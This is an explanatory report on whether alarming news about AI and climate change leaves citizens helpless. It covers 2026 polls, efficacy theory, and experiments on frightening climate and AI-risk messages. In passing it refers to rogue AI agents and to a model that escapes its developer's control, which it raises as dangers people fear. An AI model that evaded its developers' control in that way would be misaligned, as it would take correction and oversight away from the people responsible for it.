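# Helplessness about AI and climate news, and what citizens can do about AI risk

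## How people feel about AI and climate news

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing, programming or planning. AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI. It includes current harms, such as job loss and fraud, and harms that may come later, such as people losing control of advanced systems. The most extreme is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Arguments about extinction usually concern superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The few companies that build the most capable models are called frontier developers. Legislatures, regulators and courts decide which rules apply to them.

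Climate change became a public concern decades before AI did, and it puts individuals in a similar position. The danger is large, and distant governments and companies make most of the decisions. Both subjects produce a steady supply of alarming news, and many people who follow it come to feel that nothing they do will matter. Citizens can try to influence decisions about AI by writing to representatives, joining advocacy groups, voting, marching, signing letters, boycotting products, suing, and opposing data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Whether any of this works is an empirical question, and the climate movement is a useful comparison because social scientists have studied it for longer.

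Researchers disagree about the size of AI risk. Published guesses at extinction risk from people in the field range from far below 1% to well above 50%, and there is no agreed method for choosing between them. This report covers the narrower question of what influences the decisions of governments and companies. Readers who worry about jobs but think extinction is far-fetched need the same answer to that question as readers who fear the worst.

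### The polls of 2026

In September 2026, several American pollsters asked about AI within about two weeks of one another. There had been warnings that month about rogue AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), and heads of frontier AI developers had themselves called for a slowdown.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about what AI could potentially do, so the result does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using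 AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing the harm. The risks that frighten people most may not be the ones that move them to act, and testing this requires experiments.

Quinnipiac's policy questions are more informative because some of them include a trade-off. Eighty-six per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that, in the same poll, 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% put innovation first. Given four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll story from 18 September, also reported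 that Americans preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Seventy-four per cent told Quinnipiac that they had not so much trust (29%) or none at all (45%) in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot.

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. 23% thought the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% thought the Republicans would, and 39% trusted neither party.

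Surveys repeated over several years suggest that general concern about AI is a settled attitude rather than a sudden panic. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned, the same share as in the summer of 2023. The large rise came earlier, from 37% in late 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently. Overall concern held steady after 2023 even though people were hearing more about AI. In a separate survey of 5,119 adults in February, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 48% had heard or read a lot about it, up from 33% in 2023. Concern about jobs did grow, with the share expecting AI to reduce their number rising from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

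All these polls are of limited use for predicting politics because they measure opinion about AI on its own, whereas voters and politicians weigh it against rent, wars and hospital waiting times. Political scientists call that relative weight salience, and even a question about voting may not measure it. On 29 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but a voter can have that preference and still choose a candidate based on the price of food. There is some reason to suspect that salience is low. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, and 61% expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives a lot.

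### Worry and helplessness

Someone can worry about a danger and still believe they can do something about it, so worry alone doesn't show whether a person feels helpless or will act. Pollsters regularly measure worry but rarely measure helplessness, which makes the common claim that people feel helpless about AI harder to check than it sounds.

The nearest thing to a direct measure of helplessness about AI is a Pew survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reported that 57% felt they had not too much or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30% felt they had some, and 13% a great deal or quite a bit. Sixty-one per cent wanted more control over how it is used, up from 55% a year earlier. These answers concern AI in people's own lives, such as a chatbot on a bank's phone line or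 a summary at the top of a search page. They don't measure whether people believe voters can get a law on AI passed.

Some people do feel this broader helplessness. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the September poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who imagined self-driving lorries taking over his motorway. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. It is unknown how many people would agree with him, because no national poll from 2026 appears to have asked directly whether people feel powerless over the course of AI. YouGov's spring survey came close. It let people choose any number of feelings from a list, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned", 23% "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed", but the list did not include "powerless" or "helpless".

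The evidence is better on climate than on AI. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil, Finland and the United States. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than half said it made them feel powerless, and more than half said it made them feel helpless. Over 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Distress was higher among those who thought their governments were responding badly. That fits the idea that unresponsive institutions cause despair, although despair may equally affect how young people see their governments. The respondents came from online panels, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Nobody has published a study of comparable size on AI.

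Some people deal with bad news by avoiding it. The Reuters Institute at Oxford surveys news audiences in 48 markets every year, and its *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 1* (2026) gives the latest figures. Forty-two per cent of people sometimes or often avoid the news, about the same as the year before but up from 29% in 2017. Interest in news has fallen by about 15 percentage points in five years, to below half. Jim Egan, the report's lead author, linked the decline partly to competition for attention on people's phones and partly to the "disillusionment and anxiety" that ran through the answers.

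In the institute's 2022 report, 43% of people who avoided the news said it had too much politics and Covid-19, 36% said it lowered their mood, and 29% felt worn out by it. Only 16% said it left them feeling powerless. These answers concern news in general and predate the current coverage of AI, but they are evidence against the idea that powerlessness is the main reason people avoid the news. Only experiments, not surveys like this one, can establish whether gloomy climate reporting makes readers give up or whether already discouraged readers notice the gloom.

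### Learned helplessness and the four kinds of efficacy

The scientific term people use for this feeling is learned helplessness, which means failing to use an available way out after experiencing events one could not influence. It comes from experiments published in 1967 by the American psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier. They gave electric shocks to dogs in harnesses. Some dogs could end a shock by pressing a panel, while others received shocks of the same length but had panels that did nothing. The researchers then put all the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the earlier shocks soon learned to jump. Most of the others stopped trying and endured the shocks. Both groups had received the same shocks in the harness, so the difference had to come from whether they could control them.

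Half a century later, Maier and Seligman revised the theory. Brain studies had persuaded them that passivity is an animal's default reaction to prolonged stress, and that animals have to learn that they have control. The experiments on dogs were very different from reading the news. Someone who reads about melting ice has usually not tried to stop it and failed, and nobody has shown that headlines affect people as the shocks affected dogs. If the revised theory does apply to news readers, having an effect on something, even a small one, should help them more than reassurance.

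"Helpless" is also too broad a word to help someone decide what to do about the feeling. Psychologists and political scientists distinguish several beliefs about one's power to act, which they call kinds of efficacy. Four matter for political action, and a person can lack any one while holding the others. This could be true of a school nurse who has read about AI risk and is deciding whether to email her state legislator in support of a safety bill.

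Self-efficacy is the belief that one is able to carry out an action. A nurse may lack the self-efficacy to contact her legislator about an AI bill because she does not know who represents her, or because she expects to get a technical term wrong and look foolish. A website that finds her legislator from her address and a page of plain facts about the bill would probably be enough to give her that belief.

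Suppose instead that she could write the email in five minutes but expects an assistant to delete it unread. She lacks response efficacy, the belief that the action would work if carried out. She needs evidence rather than a template, such as an account from someone inside a legislative office of what happens to incoming messages. If the evidence shows that visits work better than emails, the honest remedy is to suggest a visit.

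A nurse may accept that a legislator would notice five hundred emails but doubt that anyone else will send one. She then lacks a sense of collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can bring about a result. Polls help a little, because if she thinks her view of safety standards is unusual, she may be surprised to learn that 86% of the country shares it. Meeting forty people from her district who are writing the same week should help more, because writing takes more effort than agreeing with a pollster.

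The last belief is external political efficacy, the belief that those in power respond to people like oneself. Without it, the nurse can imagine the whole district writing in and the legislator still siding with the companies. Only officials can restore this belief, for example by sending a reply that addresses her argument or by voting against a donor's wishes. In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans had not too much or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. This is indirect evidence, because the question was about competence, and people who expect Congress to listen may still expect it to write a bad law.

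External efficacy, which concerns the people in power, is easy to confuse with response efficacy, which concerns a particular act. The nurse might trust her legislator to listen but think email is the wrong tool. Her neighbour might think all politicians are indifferent but still expect an email to work three weeks before a close election.

People can be wrong in either direction about any of these beliefs. Someone who thinks sending an email is futile may be right, and persuading her otherwise would then mislead her. Response efficacy in particular, the belief that an action works, should be based on what past campaigns have achieved.

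### Levels of result and the counterfactual

Campaigners tend to report their own activity, such as the number of signatures, marchers and emails sent. These figures measure mobilisation, meaning how many people turned their concern into action, but not what that action achieved. Its effect can stop at any of five levels.

| Level of result | What counts | How it can come to nothing more |
|---|---|---|
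| Attention | Press coverage, a debate in a legislature, a shift in the polls | Officials discuss the problem and move on |
| A public promise | A politician or company makes a commitment on the record | Nobody can enforce it |
| A formal decision | A vote, a refused permit, a court ruling | A second chamber, a veto or an appeal undoes it |
| A rule in force | A law or order that binds developers now | Enforcement is weak, or a higher authority overrides it |
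| Changed conduct by AI developers | A company tests, delays, discloses or withdraws something because of the pressure | The company reverts once attention fades |

In the United States, a particular hazard at the fourth level is pre-emption, in which a federal law or order blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. Campaigns do not have to go through the levels in order. A developer may change its conduct because it fears a law that never passes, and a rule may be in force for years without changing much of what developers do. For someone concerned about AI risk, the last level matters most, because a law makes people safer only if it changes what companies do.

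Showing that a campaign changed public opinion requires knowing what opinion would have been without it. In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, but that majority existed before the month's warnings. When Pew asked a similar question in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. The two pollsters used different wording and answer options, so the comparison could miss a small change.

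The climate movement has faced the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Campaigners fought American coal plants one by one during the 2010s, and a great many closed. But cheap natural gas was making coal unprofitable in the same years, so some of those plants would have closed without the protests, and counting closures overstates the campaign's effect. Visible results can also understate a campaign's effect, since a group that lobbies for a year and sees no new law may have prevented one that would have made things worse.

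Researchers can't observe what would have happened without a campaign, but they can estimate it. The most reliable method is a randomised experiment. For instance, researchers can randomly choose which legislators receive letters, then compare how the two groups vote. When they can't randomise, they look for similar places that had no campaign, or check whether a decision-maker had already decided what to do before the pressure began. Officials' own accounts of why they acted are useful when there is no better evidence, although politicians have reasons to credit voters and companies have reasons to deny that protesters influenced them. Most campaigns about AI are recent and have no comparison group, so judgements about their effects have to rely on timing and officials' accounts.

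## Experiments on frightening climate news

Randomised experiments can help show whether bad news stops people from acting, and psychologists and communication researchers have run dozens of them on climate change. Some of the results look contradictory because the teams measured different things, such as how people felt or what they did. Feelings and actions don't always match, since a reader can feel helpless and still sign a petition, or feel inspired and do nothing.

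### A message of doom in 63 countries

In the largest of these experiments, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues analysed answers from 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). They had randomly assigned each person to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. The interventions came from 36 proposals by behavioural scientists for encouraging people to act on climate change.

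One of the 11 was deliberately bleak. It told readers that if they were worrying about polar bears and rising seas, "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The text described consequences rather than remedies, and the pictures were equally bleak. Of the other ten, one cited the agreement of 99% of climate scientists, one described past successes of collective action, and one asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult in 2055.

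Afterwards everyone rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, including carbon taxes and better public transport. They also said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. Finally, participants could do the tedious task of searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid to have a real tree planted.

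The bleak message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. The researchers estimated a 94% probability that the true figure was between 9.8% and 14.6%. The message left average support for climate policy roughly unchanged, and people who read it did less of the tree-planting work than the control group.

These three results are easier to reconcile because the tasks demand different things. Sharing a post takes a second, and fear gives people a reason to warn others. The content of the post may also have mattered. It was a tip that dropping meat and dairy from two meals out of three, described as an easy way to fight climate change, could cut food-related emissions by 60%. The survey had frightened people without offering a remedy, and the post gave them one to share. The researchers left the third of participants who did not use social media out of the sharing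 comparison.

Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, combined 76 experiments with 76,033 participants and found that messages of all kinds moved policy support less than they moved belief in climate change. They suggest that one reason is that most climate policies would cost somebody money. In the 63-country experiment, policy support also had limited room to rise, because it already averaged about 72 on a scale of 0 to 100. But among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 on the same kind of scale, the bleak message reduced support for policy. They may have thought the message was exaggerated, though the experiment didn't test why their support fell.

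The fall in tree planting is the result that looks most like paralysis. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that a vivid account of the danger may make planting a few trees seem futile, as the theory of learned helplessness would predict. But the letter to a future child and an appeal to work together with one's compatriots also reduced tree planting, and neither is gloomy. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took the most time. The control group could stop reading Dickens after ten seconds and start the number pages less tired. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but some of the reductions remained, so tiredness may not fully explain the fall.

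Another possibility is that people who had just declared their support for climate policy felt they had done their part. But in every group, stronger supporters also planted more trees, which counts somewhat against this idea, although keen people may do more of both. There is also some contrary evidence about effort. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* tested several of the same interventions and found some support for the view that the doom-and-gloom text makes people more willing to put in effort for the climate. On present evidence, a single frightening text makes people more likely to share information about climate change, and nobody has shown that it makes them give up.

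### Problems, solutions and a week of headlines

The bleak message was an extreme piece of writing. Critics of ordinary journalism argue more broadly that steady coverage of problems without solutions teaches readers to be helpless. Researchers tested this claim on 1,359 adults in Germany in an experiment published in *Environment and Behavior*. Participants read an article of about 1,000 words on either the switch to renewable energy or urban development. One version of each article focused on problems, as most news does, and the other on solutions. A control group read about diving. Before and after reading, everyone rated statements such as "I feel like I have little control over the mitigation of climate change."

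Helplessness fell by 1.03 points among those who read about solutions and by 0.27 points among those who read about problems. The gap of 0.76 is a little under a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores typically differ. That is a small effect, but chance alone would rarely produce it. There was less support for the charge that ordinary journalism makes readers feel more helpless, since scores also fell slightly among those who read the problem stories.

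The other kind of story relieved helplessness, but the problem stories did more to strengthen climate attitudes, a measure that combined belief in climate change, worry about it and support for action. Attitude scores rose by 0.94 points among readers of problem stories and by 0.43 points in the control group, again a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Neither kind of story made people noticeably more motivated to act. Readers whose helplessness fell did tend to become more motivated, and the researchers calculated that solution stories might raise motivation by reducing helplessness, but that result was only just statistically significant. Their measure of helplessness was also weak. Answers to its seven statements agreed poorly with one another, scoring 0.49 on an index where psychologists usually want at least 0.7. Only four people clicked on any of the links for donating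 to climate organisations at the end of the survey.

Reading one article cannot reproduce the effect of following the news for years. Skurka, Myrick and Yang (2023), in *Fanning the flames or burning out?*, came a little closer with two experiments on repeated exposure. In the first, participants read a different threatening climate story on each of three consecutive days, and their fear did not wear off. Myrick said in Penn State's *Doom-and-gloom climate news may scare but also encourage audiences* that three days of such stories were associated with less hope, but the published paper reports only that the stories had no consistent effect on hope.

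The second experiment lasted seven days and used headlines in the form of Twitter posts. In an example from Prince George Citizen's *Does 'doom-and-gloom' climate news motivate or paralyze you?*, some participants read that summers could become "too hot for humans", next to a picture of a melting, smoking Earth. Others read that summers could be "warmer than usual for many", next to an ordinary picture of the planet. Fear and intentions to act increased at first and levelled off after about six exposures. People's belief that they could make a difference and the importance they attached to climate change rose steadily through the week. All these changes were small.

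The rise in efficacy surprised Skurka, who had expected a week of threats without solutions to wear people down. He suggested that people cope with an unpleasant feeling by persuading themselves that they have some control. But efficacy rose just as much among people who saw the mild headlines, and if coping with fear were the cause, it should have risen more steeply among those who saw the frightening ones. Myrick's view that daily coverage makes a subject seem important, however alarming the coverage is, fits the result better. Answering the same questions every day may also have had some effect.

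The one difference was that people who saw frightening headlines were generally more willing to share the information than people who saw mild ones, which matches the 63-country result. Other research also suggests that grimmer forecasts don't necessarily lower people's confidence. *Tipping points ahead?* compared several ways of presenting climate predictions to about 380 people, some describing gradual change and others sudden, nonlinear change. The groups did not differ in negative feeling, self-efficacy or collective efficacy.

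Both of Skurka's samples leaned young and female and were already quite concerned about the climate, so older or sceptical readers might react differently. A week is also a short time to study these reactions. Participants in an experiment have agreed to keep reading, but in daily life discouraged readers can stop, and about four in ten people say they sometimes or often avoid the news. This kind of experiment would miss people who stop reading when they feel helpless.

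### The advice to give people hope

If fear doesn't reliably motivate people, the usual advice is to offer hope instead. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023) tested that advice in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, a meta-analysis that statistically averaged the results of 46 separate studies. The title refers to some climate campaigners' worry that hope can make people passive. The meta-analysis covered many kinds of engagement, from eating less meat to supporting climate policies and joining public campaigns.

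Studies that simply asked people how hopeful they were found that hopeful people tended to be more engaged, but the link was weak. The average correlation was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If 200 people were divided into a more hopeful half and a less hopeful half, a correlation of this size would mean that about 56 of the 100 more hopeful people were also in the more engaged half, compared with 44 of the 100 less hopeful people.

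A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Taking part in a campaign may make people hopeful, or a belief that their actions work may make them both hopeful and active. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which the link between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed once the researchers accounted for that belief.

What people were hopeful about mattered more than how hopeful they were. Hope about actions that people could take themselves or with others correlated with engagement at 0.40, compared with 0.13 for hope about climate change in general. Hope based on the belief that climate change was not a serious problem or would solve itself correlated with lower engagement (−0.40). Whether people are hopeful about the climate is therefore a poor question to ask on its own, since both activists and deniers can say yes.

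Experiments test the advice better, because researchers try to make people hopeful and then see what they do. The table shows what Geiger and colleagues found for each approach, in standard deviations. An effect of 1 would mean that participants shifted, on average, by as much as a typical person differs from the mean.

| Approach | Example | Tests | Average effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
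| Societal efficacy | News of recent climate policies, or pictures of climate marches | 12 | 0.05 |
| Importance | Reasons why dealing with climate change matters | 6 | 0.12 |
| Personal efficacy | Information that a government agency is likely to listen to citizens' comments | 2 | 0.18 |
| Preserving the status quo | A promise that conditions can stay as they are if people act | 3 | −0.19 |
| Several of these combined | A message with two or more of the elements above | 8 | 0.04 |
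| In-depth experience | A training programme or a computer simulation | 2 | 0.49 |

Most people who recommend a hopeful message probably mean the kind in the first row, which says that society can still solve the problem. Its effect was 0.05 standard deviations. If someone picked one person at random who had read such a message and one who had not, the reader would be the more engaged about 51 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. With 12 tests, the researchers could not distinguish this effect from zero. These messages did no measurable harm either, so there is little support for the fear that they make people complacent.

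The larger figures lower in the table need caution. The result for personal efficacy comes from two messages in a single study and was not clearly different from zero. The 0.49 for in-depth experiences comes from two studies without control groups. They compared the same people before and after the experience, so other influences could have contributed to the change. Still, a training programme could plausibly do more than a paragraph of text. People practise something and come away with evidence of what they can do, which should help, according to the revised theory of learned helplessness.

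Even when a message increased engagement, hope may not have been the cause. If it were, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. Geiger and colleagues found this pattern, but it disappeared when they removed one unusual study. Nearly all the experiments measured engagement right after the message, so they cannot show whether hope keeps people going through years of slow progress, which is the benefit its defenders often claim.

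### Why environmental groups write gloomy emails

University of Michigan's *Negative sentiment in environmental advocacy emails boosts engagement* (2024) describes a study of emails from the Environmental Defense Fund, a large American environmental charity. Sol Hart, Stuart Soroka and Dan Hiaeshutter-Rice examined 2,724 email campaigns from 2011 to 2020, which went to nearly 330 million addresses in all, with some addresses receiving many emails. Emails with a more negative tone got more opens and link clicks.

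According to SciComm Bites' *Climate Doom Sometimes Works*, the researchers measured tone with a program that counted positive words, such as "friends", and negative words, such as "aggressive", in each message. The program subtracted the negative count from the positive count and divided the result by the total number of words. Negative tone was still linked to engagement after the researchers controlled for the email's subject, which they did because some subjects attract more interest than others.

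The charity chose which emails to make gloomy, so this was not an experiment. A new threat to a popular law would lead to both an alarmed email and a lot of clicks, and the threat might cause more of those clicks than the wording does. People also decide whether to open an email before they have read most of it, so the subject line or the day's events probably explain part of the link between gloomy wording and opens.

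Subscribers differ from the public in ways that could affect the result. They have chosen to hear from an environmental organisation, so most already think the problem is serious, and they are more likely than others to be interested in politics. They may read bad news as a reason to act because, unlike people with no connection to any group, they already know of things to do and have perhaps done some of them. In the 63-country experiment, the bleak message reduced support for policy among people with weaker belief in climate change, and few such people would be on this mailing list.

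Randomised tests on supporters have had a similar result. *Making activists out of environmentalists* (2022) reports a series of experiments in which a local environmental group sent different supporters different versions of the same appeal, asking them to do something more demanding than read an email. Negative wording such as "stop dirty energy" did better than positive wording such as "promote clean energy". Because the versions were assigned at random, the wording must have caused the difference. The negative wording was also unusual, because "stop dirty energy" includes both a problem and an action to take against it.

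Negative words attract general readers as well. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an analysis of 105,000 headlines from Upworthy, a news site that tested different headlines for the same stories between 2012 and 2015. Negative wording made readers more likely to click, and sadness seemed to matter more than anger. This helps explain why so much news is gloomy. Clicks show attention, but neither this analysis nor the Environmental Defense Fund study measured whether readers later wrote to anyone, gave money or went to a meeting.

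### Fear with something to do about it

Health researchers studied frightening messages long before climate communicators did. In the 1960s Howard Leventhal and colleagues at Yale University gave students booklets, some much more frightening than others, that urged them to have a tetanus injection. The more frightening booklets strengthened students' intentions but made little difference to who went for an injection. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and a suggestion to plan when they would go. About 28% of them had the injection, compared with 3% of those who received only the warning. These practical details did not work without a warning, so some fear seemed to be necessary.

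The American communication researcher Kim Witte later turned findings like this into a theory, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people facing a threat judge how serious it is and whether they can do anything effective about it. As *The Use of Social Networking Sites and Pro-Environmental Behaviors* summarises the theory, people try to control the danger if their sense of efficacy outweighs their sense of risk, but if the risk outweighs their efficacy, they try to control their fear, for instance by denying the problem or avoiding information about it. A sense of efficacy requires believing both that one can carry out a remedy (self-efficacy) and that it will work (response efficacy).

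The first half of the theory has good support outside climate research. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with more than 27,000 people, and found that frightening messages had an average effect of about 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Messages that also told people what they could do had larger effects. The second half of the theory has less support, because the researchers did not identify any circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired. Much of this research was about health, and Rode and colleagues describe the results of fear-based messages on environmental subjects as mixed.

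Climate experiments give some support to combining a threat with a sense that people can do something about it. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment on Canadian university students that varied both. The most effective version stressed what would be lost and also gave students a sense of efficacy. It did better than a more optimistic version with the same efficacy content, even though the optimistic version left students more hopeful. The local group's appeal to "stop dirty energy" also fits this pattern. The 63-country experiment, in which frightened people were especially willing to share a simple tip about food, fits it more loosely.

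Other results fit the theory less well. A week of threatening headlines with no solutions should have left people defensive, but their sense of efficacy rose. The German solution stories lowered helplessness, which should have raised motivation, but motivation hardly changed. One explanation is that a story about a city's successful housing policy shows what a city council can do but gives readers nothing to do themselves. The messages about societal efficacy in the hope experiments were similar, and they had almost no effect.

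The health research also has limited application to climate change because a tetanus injection protects the person who has it, whatever anyone else does, while nobody can protect themselves from climate change by writing a letter or giving up meat. A doubtful reader therefore has good reason to ask whether enough other people will join in. To be convincing, a remedy for a shared danger has to include collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together. Telling people to calculate their own emissions leaves that out, and *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that feedback on people's personal carbon footprints did not change their behaviour.

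The best support for this view comes from a recent American experiment that measured political action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 people, a sample matched to the make-up of the population. The most consistently effective intervention stressed that people can make a difference by acting together and that taking action is good for them emotionally. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, a large effect for a short message, though this was the best result among several kinds of advocacy. Because the message combined two ideas, the result does not show how much each contributed.

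### Whether acting relieves distress

People with climate anxiety are commonly advised to take action because it will make them feel better. If that is true, joining a campaign could benefit them even before the campaign achieves anything. The evidence that acting helps is encouraging but limited.

In 2022 Sarah Schwartz and colleagues published a survey of 284 students aged 18 to 35. Students whose climate anxiety interfered with their sleep or concentration tended to have more symptoms of depression. That link was weaker among those who took collective action, such as joining a group or a protest. Individual action, such as saving energy at home, made no similar difference. Schwartz and colleagues suggested that collective action may be a buffer, which is plausible because a group provides company and a sense that others care.

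The survey was correlational, however, and took place at one point in time. Depression drains people's energy, so students with fewer symptoms may have found it easier to go to meetings. Distress can also push people towards activism. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed more than 12,000 people in 32 countries and reported in 2022 that those with more climate anxiety had lower mental wellbeing in almost every country. In 12 of the countries, they were also more likely to take part in environmental activism. If anxiety leads people to activism, a one-time survey would find many anxious activists even if activism was helping all of them.

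Researchers can get round this by helping people to become active and following them over time. Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026), in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, describe a six-week programme of lessons and activities for 31 university students in the Netherlands, with a comparison group of 27. The students recorded their climate-related behaviour for two weeks before the programme, two weeks after it and two weeks three months later. Their advocacy, activism and civic participation increased. The size of the increase is uncertain because the groups were so small, but the study suggests that people can learn to take part in politics within weeks. A similar trial with several hundred people could show whether distress falls once people take part.

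## Experiments on warnings about AI

Campaigners who warn about AI have to choose which danger to talk about. AI could put people out of work, push up electricity bills, lead children to become attached to chatbots or, at the extreme, kill everyone. Climate campaigners have an easier choice, because floods, heat and failed harvests share a cause and, largely, a remedy. AI harms need different remedies, and limiting a data centre's water use, for example, does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control. Only a handful of experiments have compared these warnings, and organisations with an interest in campaigning ran several of them.

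### A British trial with a real petition

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran the most relevant trial, which was randomised. The Lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick out flattering results later. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and the Lab then measured, on an index from 0 to 100, how willing they were to act.

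The results appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay that a technology founder posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI safety. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than one in four participants also signed a real petition calling for AI regulation.

The essay does not explain how the Lab calculated the index, so it is unclear what extinction's score of 14 means. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab gave the most mobilising harm 100 and scaled the others to match. Suppose, for illustration, that the index tracked signatures and that 30% of people who read about the environment signed. If 0 means the 25% who would have signed without reading anything, a score of 14 means 25.7% signed, about four percentage points fewer than for the environment.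 If 0 means nobody signed, a score of 14 means about 4% signed, and the gap is 26 points. A gap that large should change a campaign's plans, but a four-point gap might disappear if someone rewrote the texts.

Small differences may also be due to chance. The Lab's director planned to divide the participants in each country into eight groups, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the British trial kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of five or six percentage points between two groups' signing rates. The proposal also warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail outside it. The Lab also works on climate campaigns, and the Climate Emergency Fund is one of its funders. Random assignment leaves little room for bias towards environmental results, although the researchers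 still chose what each text said.

The petition result doesn't show how many signatures the texts produced without the signing rate among people who read nothing. According to the same essay, 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. If the participants were typical, most of those who favoured regulation did not sign a petition for it when shown one.

An online experiment by Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and his team offers some evidence for the environment's high score. Negative messages about AI and the environment raised support for regulation and lowered support for government subsidies. But autonomous weapons may be the danger that alarms people most. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported that, in Social Change Lab's research, they were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

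The Lab found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to others, especially people they felt responsible for. But this correlation doesn't show that making people angrier produces signatures, because people who already distrust technology companies may be both angrier and readier to sign. Well before the trial, in NationofChange's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), the Lab's director had put anger first among the ingredients of a successful movement.

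Other research on petitions is less favourable to anger, which may help a campaign reach people more than it helps recruit them. McLaughlin (2018), in *Change is an emotional state of mind*, showed people an online petition modelled on those on Change.org. Negative wording made readers angrier and more anxious, but anxiety, not anger, increased petition-related action. A study of 24,785 real Change.org petitions, described in PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online*, found that outraged language helped petitions spread but did not always bring in signatures.

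### Choosing between 18 messages

Extinction also came last in an American test that used a different method. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, a term that covers extinction and comparable catastrophes. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling reasons to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

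Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which had the most consistent results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of those about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk did worst overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although it came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages they might otherwise all rate highly. It produces a ranking, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them would persuade people, or none would. It also relies on people knowing what would persuade them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field trial with 350,000 people that casts doubt on this. People said gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions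 with pictures of floods did better on Facebook.

Jobs may be an example of the same problem. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That could explain why jobs came first when Americans compared messages but scored only 58 in the British trial. However, the results of the two studies match only on extinction, and they don't show which harm moves people most, because the American test had no environmental theme.

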